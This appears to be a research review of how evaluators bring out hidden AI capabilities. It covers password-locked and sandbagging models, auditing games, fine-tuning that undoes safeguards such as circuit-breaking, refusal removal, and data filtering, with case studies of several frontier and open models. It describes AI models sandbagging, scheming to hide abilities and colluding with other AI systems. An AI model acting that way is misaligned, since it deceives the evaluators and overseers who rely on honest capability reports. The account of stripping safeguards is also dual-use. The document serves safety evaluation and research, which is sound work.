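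The researchers got the correct values for the eleven models by running each one with its password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation. That paper instead supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability without a password and provides a rough substitute for the unlocked model.

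### One demonstration in the auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested fine-tuning on much larger models. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations split into a red team that prepared five models and a blue team that had to identify which were sandbagging.

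Two of the models, which the red team called Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without a password, they imitated a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. The other three models had no locks, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

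In the second phase of the game, the blue team could train the models. It fine-tuned them for many passes on a single transcript of a Claude model correctly solving a task from the evaluation, and kept the version with the highest score. This always brought Cedar above its password score. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by 35 points.

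Oak's password raises its score on those exercises by only 13 points, so one demonstration "recovered" about 270% of the hidden performance. The password score measures what the model can do under one favourable condition, which may not be the most it can do. Fine-tuning can raise the score further by bringing out abilities the password doesn't or by teaching new ones. A method that recovers 100% of the gap may therefore still leave some of the model's ability unused.

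Unlocked models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the blue team knew to be unlocked, gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Some of these gains may come from keeping the best-scoring version, since the highest score is more likely to be a lucky one.

Most of the models learned to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly from one demonstration. One was enough because the opponent in this test always responds in the same way, so a model can win every time by copying the moves in the transcript.

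A large gain from one demonstration is therefore not enough to show that a model was hiding an ability. Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it didn't have time to test them all. But an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can perform doesn't need to know why its first score was low. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than determining whether it was deliberate.

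### When training on something else fails

Training on other tasks did not open Oak's narrow lock. A demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised Oak's score by 7 points on part of that test but had no effect on the hacking exercises. Cedar, which had a broad lock, gained 17 points on the hacking exercises from a demonstration of a science question. Based on Greenblatt and colleagues' results, we would have expected more transfer to Oak's hidden ability. Evaluators can't know in advance how narrow a lock is, so they need demonstrations from the task they care about.

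This kind of transfer wouldn't show that a model is locked either. The small Llama model gained as much on BIG-Bench Hard from a programming transcript as from a transcript of that benchmark.

The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but none of the models got better at the evaluations, and their scores on most tasks fell. This makes sense for Cedar and Oak, because their low scores came from weak answers rather than refusals. In earlier studies, training against refusals had brought out models' hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues think this may be because those studies often used training examples much closer to the evaluation tasks.

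Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires good demonstrations, which may be impossible to produce for open-ended research or for tasks the model does better than any available expert. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge the answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that demonstrations from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems.

### Artificial locks and natural latent abilities

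Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock because they have just practised the hidden ability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' method, half of the examples used to train the lock show strong answers to prompts containing the password. In a commentary on the paper, Roger and Greenblatt, who both worked on it, conclude that elicitation is probably fairly easy when the model has good answers readily available. An ability that a model picked up in pretraining and has hardly used since may take more examples to bring out.

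A lock added by fine-tuning may also be superficial. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small networks of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the functions properly before being locked, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but still only a small number. This is reassuring about the main results, but the task is far simpler than anything in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

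On two of the four main tasks, the locked models improved slightly even when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned them on the weak model's answers. Those answers were no better than what the models already produced without the password, so any training may weaken such a lock a little. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, but experiments of this kind still need a control in which the model trains on unhelpful text, because a weak lock can make an elicitation method look powerful.

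How researchers train a test model also affects how well interpretability methods work on it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of similar texts leaves clear signs of its purpose in a model's activations, and that mixing in unrelated text reduces these signs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) concludes that how easy such models are to interpret depends strongly on how researchers trained them. A method that works on a model recently fine-tuned to hide an ability may therefore do much worse when an ability is hidden for some other reason.

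Natural latent abilities may not be hidden by a single mechanism, as they are in password-locked models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's low starting score in maths had several causes, and no single prompt would have fixed them all. Reinforcement learning may also have fewer successes to reinforce in natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their weak models to imitate strong ones, then trained the locked models to imitate the weak ones, which made occasional successes more likely. A model with a natural latent ability may never show it during training.

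The results could also be too optimistic for a scheming model, one that deceives its developers, here by sandbagging, to pursue its own goals. Roger and Greenblatt note that such a model might influence how it generalises from training to keep its abilities hidden, whereas nobody controlled how the password-locked models generalised. They add that a scheming model might instead be easier to unlock, because more capable models generally need fewer examples to learn. Experiments on password-locked models can't show which effect would be larger.

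*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied hidden knowledge that researchers had not planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers tried to elicit this knowledge with 90 questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly.

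The three most reliable methods were leaving out the chat template, putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Leaving out the chat template had also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in maths. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but none of them eliminated false answers.

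These results support the finding from password-locked models that narrow or unrelated training can sometimes unlock more than it targets. The comparison has limits, because the censored models suppressed facts rather than skills, and their developers had trained them to do so. The ceiling on what elicitation could recover is also uncertain again, because Casademunt and colleagues took their list of correct facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and nobody knows how many of those facts the Qwen models ever learned. A fact that is still missing after elicitation may be suppressed or may never have been learned.

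## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations underestimate models that were not fine-tuned

The results of few-example training suggest an argument about safety tests. It has four premises:

1. A small amount of training can sharply raise a model's score.
2. This is true of hazardous tasks as well as maths problems.
3. Someone likely to misuse the model could do the training.
4. The evaluators did not do it.

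If all four hold, a misuser could get better performance from the model than the evaluators did, so the developer can't treat the recorded score as the upper bound that an inability case needs. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If the developer's threshold on a test is 60% and the model scores 20%, training that adds 10 points leaves the model well below the threshold, but training that adds 45 points takes it above. Evaluators therefore have reason to measure the gap or leave a margin for it. The margin they need depends on the model, the danger and the people they are worried about.

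### Whether frontier models have much left to gain

Training on the wind problem doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average maths score but added only 1.5 points to the score of the version Alibaba had already post-trained. Frontier models get far more post-training than that version did, so they may already have most of the gains that a little more training could bring.

The usual shape of the learning curve supports this objection. In its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". On such a curve, each doubling of the training steps raises the score by about the same amount. An outsider who continued the training for another 1% of the developer's steps would get only about 1.4% of the gain from a full doubling, since log₂ 1.01 is about 0.014.

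But this calculation applies only to the kinds of task the developer trained the model on. On other tasks, the model is nearer the start of the curve, where a small amount of extra training doubles the total. Developers have good reasons to leave out hazardous tasks, or to train their models to refuse them. Training in related skills such as programming carries over to some extent, but a frontier model could still be close to its ceiling in maths and well below it in something its developer avoided.

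A post-trained model can still improve greatly with further training. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3, which was already post-trained, solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

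*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing institutes, found K3 significantly weaker than the best models at hacking. That finding was about K3 as released, and it was a poor guide to what its developer would get from more training three months later. However, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the extra training used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning and covered hundreds of task domains. The Kimi models are therefore good evidence that post-training can leave a dangerous ability far below what more training would achieve, but they don't show that an outsider could close that gap with a few examples.

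### Hacking and laboratory biology

Much of cybersecurity work can be marked automatically, as RLVR requires. In Moonshot's test, according to Maier, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A computer can check this, so the check used to score the evaluation could also provide training rewards. Misusers could build practice tasks from flaws that are already public.

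There is some direct evidence that small training sets help with hacking. Training Oak, Taylor and colleagues' password-locked 70-billion-parameter model on one successful transcript raised its hacking score far more than giving it the password did, so unlocking the model doesn't explain the whole gain. The transcript came from the evaluation itself, so the gain on new exercises might have been smaller.

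Laboratory biology is much less suited to this kind of training. No program can reliably tell whether a written procedure for growing a virus would work. Someone would have to try it, which might take weeks and would produce only one score, while Wang and colleagues' runs used up to two million. Someone trying to misuse a model could have another model score the procedures, but training would then reward whatever that model rates highly, whether or not it would work.

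Multiple-choice questions about biology are easy to mark, but training on them can raise a model's score without making it more dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing gets 25%. A model could learn this trick from rewards alone, so fine-tuning on this kind of test may lead evaluators to overestimate the model.

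How much reinforcement fine-tuning can raise a low score also depends on why the score is low. If a model knows every step of a task but often makes mistakes, rewards can make each step more reliable, and small improvements multiply over a long task. But rewards can't supply the missing facts if the model has never read about a necessary technique. Those have to come from text, either in training or in the prompt.

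Putting missing facts in the prompt can be enough for a model to answer questions about them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer easily with a particular abstract in front of them but not without it. Models that had never learned the subject did well when given the abstract. An evaluator worried about missing knowledge should therefore give the model documents or a search tool, which takes no training. The researchers point out that the danger from this is limited, because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it.

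The case for large gains from a little training is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. In biology, training would most plausibly help with tasks that a computer can check, such as data analysis, and with bringing out facts that the model learned but doesn't state.

### Who could do the training

With open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model. Once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than with a hosted service (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

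Fine-tuning methods improve, so Redwood Research suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the evaluations as new methods appear. Repeating the evaluations works if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a bad result. An open release can't be undone, so a later test may reveal a problem that nobody can fix.

Fine-tuning is cheap for small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology in about 17 hours, using two Nvidia H200 processors. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. At one byte each, those parameters would fill the memory of about 20 H200s before any training began. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a very large number of answers. An individual could rent the hardware, but the cost and skill required would rule out many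 people who could fine-tune a small model.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to create and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. Few-example training can remove this obstacle, because someone who can check answers automatically doesn't need a large collection of expert solutions and may need only a handful of problems.

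Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, training the model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. This lets the company screen the data and monitor how customers use the model. A fair test would use the same service with its protections switched on. Screening for hazardous data may not be enough, because a small, harmless-looking dataset could bring out an ability that the company believes it has suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on maths could bring out a hidden programming ability.

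Someone who steals a model's weights can do anything a user of open weights can. Fewer people would have stolen weights, but a group able to steal a frontier model from a well-defended company probably also has the skill and money to fine-tune it. If theft is a realistic possibility, evaluators should assume a generous fine-tuning budget, even for a model the developer never intends to release.

Outsiders with only ordinary access to a closed model can't change its weights, but they can write prompts, add tools and draw many samples, so evaluators should do these things thoroughly. A fine-tuned model's score may overstate what such users could achieve. It can still serve as a rough estimate of what a very large number of inventive users might find, because prompting sometimes works almost as well as training, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the wind problem.

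The argument also assumes that the evaluators did no comparable training, which isn't always true. Anthropic, for example, fine-tuned Claude 3 for one of its evaluations. Outside testers depend on the developer's help if they have to finish before an open model's weights are public, as the British and American institutes did with K3.

### What people could do and what the model might do

Redwood Research distinguishes between the danger that people will change or use a model to cause harm and the danger that the model itself will behave differently in deployment than in testing. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get from the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might act if something in deployment unlocked behaviour that it did not show in the evaluation. Fine-tuning can be useful for this second purpose even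 if no outsider will ever modify the weights, because it stands in for whatever might unlock the behaviour.

Redwood Research lists reasons a model might underperform in tests, including sandbagging, aversion to harmful tasks, and a tendency to imitate people instead of using the best available method. Developers can remove many of these habits by training a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with every request. An aversion to harm probably shows up on many tasks, so this general training would remove it. A model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks could keep doing so after this training, and evaluators would have to train it on those tasks specifically. Such narrow sandbagging may be easier to notice, because the model would be oddly bad at those tasks compared with its other abilities.

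Choosing the training tasks is difficult. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the others. If the model sandbags only on a test task, such as colluding with other AI systems, the training may not stop the sandbagging. But if they train it on collusion directly, they may teach it to collude. Redwood Research gives the example of misbehaving when a prompt gives the year as 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so a high score after such training would be weak evidence about the original model.

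Imitation may also fail if a model can distinguish its own text from text written by others. It could then predict expert demonstrations accurately during training but still underperform when writing its own answers. One remedy is to mix the model's own text with human text at irregular points, so that the model can't tell which is coming next.

Human demonstrations may also teach methods that don't suit the model. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning lets a model keep its own methods, but a sandbagging model could avoid trying the good ones, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators could tell the model which strategy to try, and then check that it makes a competent attempt.

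### The objection that fine-tuning teaches the task

With enough data, fine-tuning would let almost any model pass almost any test. If evaluators trained a model on a huge library of virology papers and then found that it knew virology, the result would reflect the training data more than the original model. On this view, a high score after fine-tuning is not evidence that the released model is dangerous.

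The objection is weaker than it seems when the concern is misuse by people. A misuser who can teach a model a dangerous skill for $1,000 is as much of a problem as one who can bring out a latent skill for the same amount. Because the cost matters, any figure for the elicitation gap needs to state a budget. A score reached within a likely misuser's budget is evidence of a real risk, whether the training elicited the ability or taught it. If the training costs far more than that, the score is weak evidence about the risk from that misuser.

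The objection is much stronger for dangers that come from the model itself. Nobody will give the deployed model the evaluators' training, so a high score after direct training could be a false alarm. But if the model still fails after thorough training on the task, it is unlikely to succeed in deployment without that training, unless it resisted the training or the training used poor examples. Direct training is therefore better at ruling out an ability than at showing that the released model has it.

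As a control, evaluators could also give the same training to an older model that they believe lacks the ability. If the older model reaches the same score as the new one, the training data probably supplied most of what was needed. If the older model is already public, the comparison also shows how much releasing the new one would add to what misusers can already do.

Reporting scores after several different amounts of fine-tuning would also help. A model that gains 30 points from ten examples and 5 more from the next 10,000 presents a different risk from one that improves steadily. The first model probably already had most of the ability, and a misuser with few resources could elicit it. Limiting access to data and computing power would be more useful for preventing misuse of the second.

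### Knowledge kept out of training

If much of the risk comes from abilities that are easy to bring back, a developer could try to keep the model from ever acquiring them by filtering the relevant documents out of the pretraining data. When post-training suppresses knowledge, the facts mostly remain in the weights, and fine-tuning only has to remove the block, which may take just a few bits of information. If the documents were filtered out, an attacker has to supply the facts, and the amount of information needed should grow with the number of facts.

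O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with versions of the unfiltered model protected by circuit-breaking. Filtering didn't harm unrelated abilities.

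The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, the basis of the 305-million-token run. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is an even better test of whether knowledge is suppressed or missing, because the articles were unrelated to the hazardous topics. This training restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge, which must therefore still have been there, but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

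Resistance to fine-tuning can therefore be evidence for an inability case, because a low score after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is a better sign that the model lacks the ability than the same score from prompting alone. The researchers caution that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more than 10,000, and that other methods of attack might work better. None of their defences worked when they combined fine-tuning with a relevant document in the prompt.

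Experiments on smaller models suggest that the protection varies a lot with the filtering method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing whole medical documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual medical tokens, including those in otherwise unrelated documents, left it about as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

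They also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The model that needed the least text had learned medicine in pretraining and then undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge. The model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text, and the one trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much. This order is consistent with missing knowledge being harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, but removing whole documents had only a small advantage over unlearning.

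In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
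|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times the resources when it had been suppressed during pretraining. This complicates the contrast between suppressed and missing knowledge. Suppression seems to be fragile when applied after the model has learned the subject, but it can be effective if it stops the model from learning the subject.

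The amounts of fine-tuning in the table are still very small. With document filtering alone, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough to restore the model, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million. Part of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored when it predicted the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Neither model had trained mainly on such papers, so a little fine-tuning could improve predictions by teaching the style of a medical paper before the model learned much medicine. Answering questions about biological threats depends more on specific facts. Evaluators who measure resistance to fine-tuning therefore need to test the dangerous ability itself.

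### The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with a model near the frontier. As it scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a late stage of training on selected data, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks. Baptista reports that it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026.

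A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, compared with 81% for the released model. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept most of the ability.

This effect is much weaker than the one filtering had on knowledge of biological threats, probably for two reasons. Moonshot made its cuts late in training, so the model may already have learned a good deal about security in pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data, and that it doesn't reliably prevent tendencies such as toxicity. Skill at exploiting software isn't clearly in either group, but a model can learn much of it from ordinary code.

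Someone who can afford to train such a large model may be able to restore the missing 9.5 points fairly easily. The tasks have automatic checks, and the released model already solves four fifths of them within three attempts, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of successes to reinforce. An attacker would need a set of known flaws to train the model on, but not Moonshot's deleted data. This prediction is based on training results from much smaller models, and the gap between the two versions doesn't measure how much such training would cost.

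The answer affects how Kimi compares with other open models. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. K3.1 Pro is behind it at 81% but would be ahead at 90.5%. Whether Moonshot's release gave misusers a better hacking model than they already had could therefore depend on how much fine-tuning raises K3.1 Pro's score, and on whether DeepSeek's model would gain as much from the same training.

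## How evaluators elicit capabilities and how much is enough

Evaluators usually can't tell how much a model's score would rise with more elicitation effort until they make that effort. They have several methods, each of which addresses a different reason for a low score.

| Method | Reason for a low score that it can remove |
|---|---|
| Better prompts | The model misreads the task or answers in the wrong form |
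| Removing refusals | The model could answer but declines |
| Tools and scaffolds | The model can't search, run code or keep track of long work |
| Many attempts | The model succeeds, but rarely |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | The model doesn't use a method that it could use |
| Reinforcement learning on similar tasks | The model too often gets steps wrong that it can do |

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it take a series of actions, such as running a command and reading the result. The last two methods are the strongest but also the most likely to teach the model something new.

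### Refusals and repeated attempts

Refusals can hide a large part of a current model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of four tests of practical laboratory biology, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. The second is the highest score the model could have reached if it had answered everything. The threshold is OpenAI's estimate of a good expert's score.

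| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions about what people normally learn only by working in the field. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Whether it beats the experts depends on how OpenAI counts those 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is probably the best estimate unless the refused questions were harder than the rest.

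Adjusting a score doesn't show what the model would have written, so developers also test helpful-only versions. These don't always score higher. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45. It makes sense to run both versions and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

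Repeated attempts matter most in hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average and solved nine scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 27% of attempts and solved six. Reporting only the average would have made the older model look much less useful than it was to an attacker who could keep trying.

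### METR's study of post-training enhancements

In 2024, METR tried to separate what a developer's post-training adds to a model from what outsiders can add afterwards. It gave agents based on GPT-4 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, making rough numerical estimates and answering difficult questions using a browser. METR first put successive versions of GPT-4 into the simplest agent, which could only run commands and Python code, then kept the newest version and improved the agent around it.

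| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023), simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The best scaffold included tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. At every step the model proposed eight actions, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. This work added 8 points. OpenAI's post-training added about 25, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

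METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and do basic work as an agent before they test it. It concluded more tentatively that a model that has already had competent training of this kind is hard to improve dramatically. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but the true gain could still be large, since a symmetric 95% interval around 8 points that includes zero also includes 16.

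METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which didn't offer reinforcement learning. Only two of the 195 tasks were about cybersecurity, and OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 less for dangerous work than for the ordinary tasks in the set, so easy gains may have remained on dangerous tasks. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts might have narrowed the 25-point gap.

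The study also found that it is easy to under-elicit a model by accident. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI went much further in 2025, trying to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before it released the model's weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had expert skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

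Training began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. Training then continued separately for each field.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with a web browser on a mixture of public and internal question sets. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, an earlier OpenAI model, insert errors into real procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. This partly gets around the difficulty of marking laboratory biology automatically, because the evaluators already know what is wrong with each procedure and nobody has to carry it out.

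For hacking, the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the type of exercise Taylor and colleagues used to test Oak. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

The training produced large gains in biology. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at correcting procedures, despite the extra training. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an evaluator could have found much of it without training the model on any biology.

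Hacking performance improved little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, which require many chained steps, the model never succeeded without hints. It had not refused hacking tasks before, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser did not help either, because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

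On the hacking tasks, Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on successful transcripts from a stronger model, and having it generate several possible actions at each step and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points. They estimated from the trend in pass@k that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might manage that many, but on someone else's live system, so many failed attempts would probably give the attacker away.

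To judge whether releasing gpt-oss would matter, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did not beat o3 on any of the hacking tests.

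According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The conclusion was reasonable, though the comparison was uneven. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. Fine-tuning might also have improved the other open models, so the comparison may overstate gpt-oss's advance on them, which is safer than understating it. A bigger concern is that a capable attacker might improve on the training data, which contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and on the simple scaffolds. The researchers also point out that comparing each new model with existing ones could let a series of releases reach a dangerous level, even if each added only a little to what was already public.

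The hacking result is some evidence against the argument that a little training could release a large hidden ability. Hacking is easy to grade automatically and OpenAI used its best methods, but the gain was still small. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general agent skills, so training on 264 more exercises could improve them only a little.

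Oak's large gain from one transcript is compatible with this result if brief training helps mainly when the developer has done little training of its own. Oak was based on an older Llama model that probably had much less training as an agent.

### What developers do with newer models

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for the evaluated tasks because anyone could do the same once the model was released. Astra's weights, by contrast, stay on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reports that its dangerous-capability evaluations of Astra used scaffolding and prompting where relevant, and helpful-only versions on some biology tests. It calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that fine-tuning, among other things, might bring out more.

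A lower bound on Astra's hacking ability was enough to classify its risk. Security experts at OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and the goal of breaking into it. Without further guidance, Astra developed a working attack in 29 hours, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", its top level for cybersecurity, so more elicitation could not have raised the classification.

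The limits of elicitation matter more in biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical and relies on low scores to rule out Critical. In one of the four tests for the Critical level, the model receives measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell and predicts how well 1,100 others will package their contents. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. A program calculates this score, so the task suits reinforcement learning, and practice on similar tasks might close such a narrow gap. Astra was much further below the thresholds on the other three tests, so one higher score would probably not have changed the overall judgement.

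When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, many of the biology tests used an earlier helpful-only version, usually with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't believe this affected its conclusions.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Its reasons included the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A few rounds of reinforcement learning seem more likely to raise a score for predicting virus shells than to overturn this conclusion, because no program can grade the originality of a research plan.

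Meta has adapted its tests to what users can do with a released model. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* accounts for the scaffolds that outside developers can build around the model. Meta also tested a version in which several agents work on an answer together, and concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that this version stays within the same risk thresholds as the original. These tests address underestimates caused by missing tools or too little computation at inference, but they don't replace training on the evaluated task.

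Google DeepMind has recently changed the timing of its tests more than its testing methods. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two main changes in the latest version are a stricter security standard and new "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Earlier testing leaves more room for error, so it can partly make up for weak elicitation.

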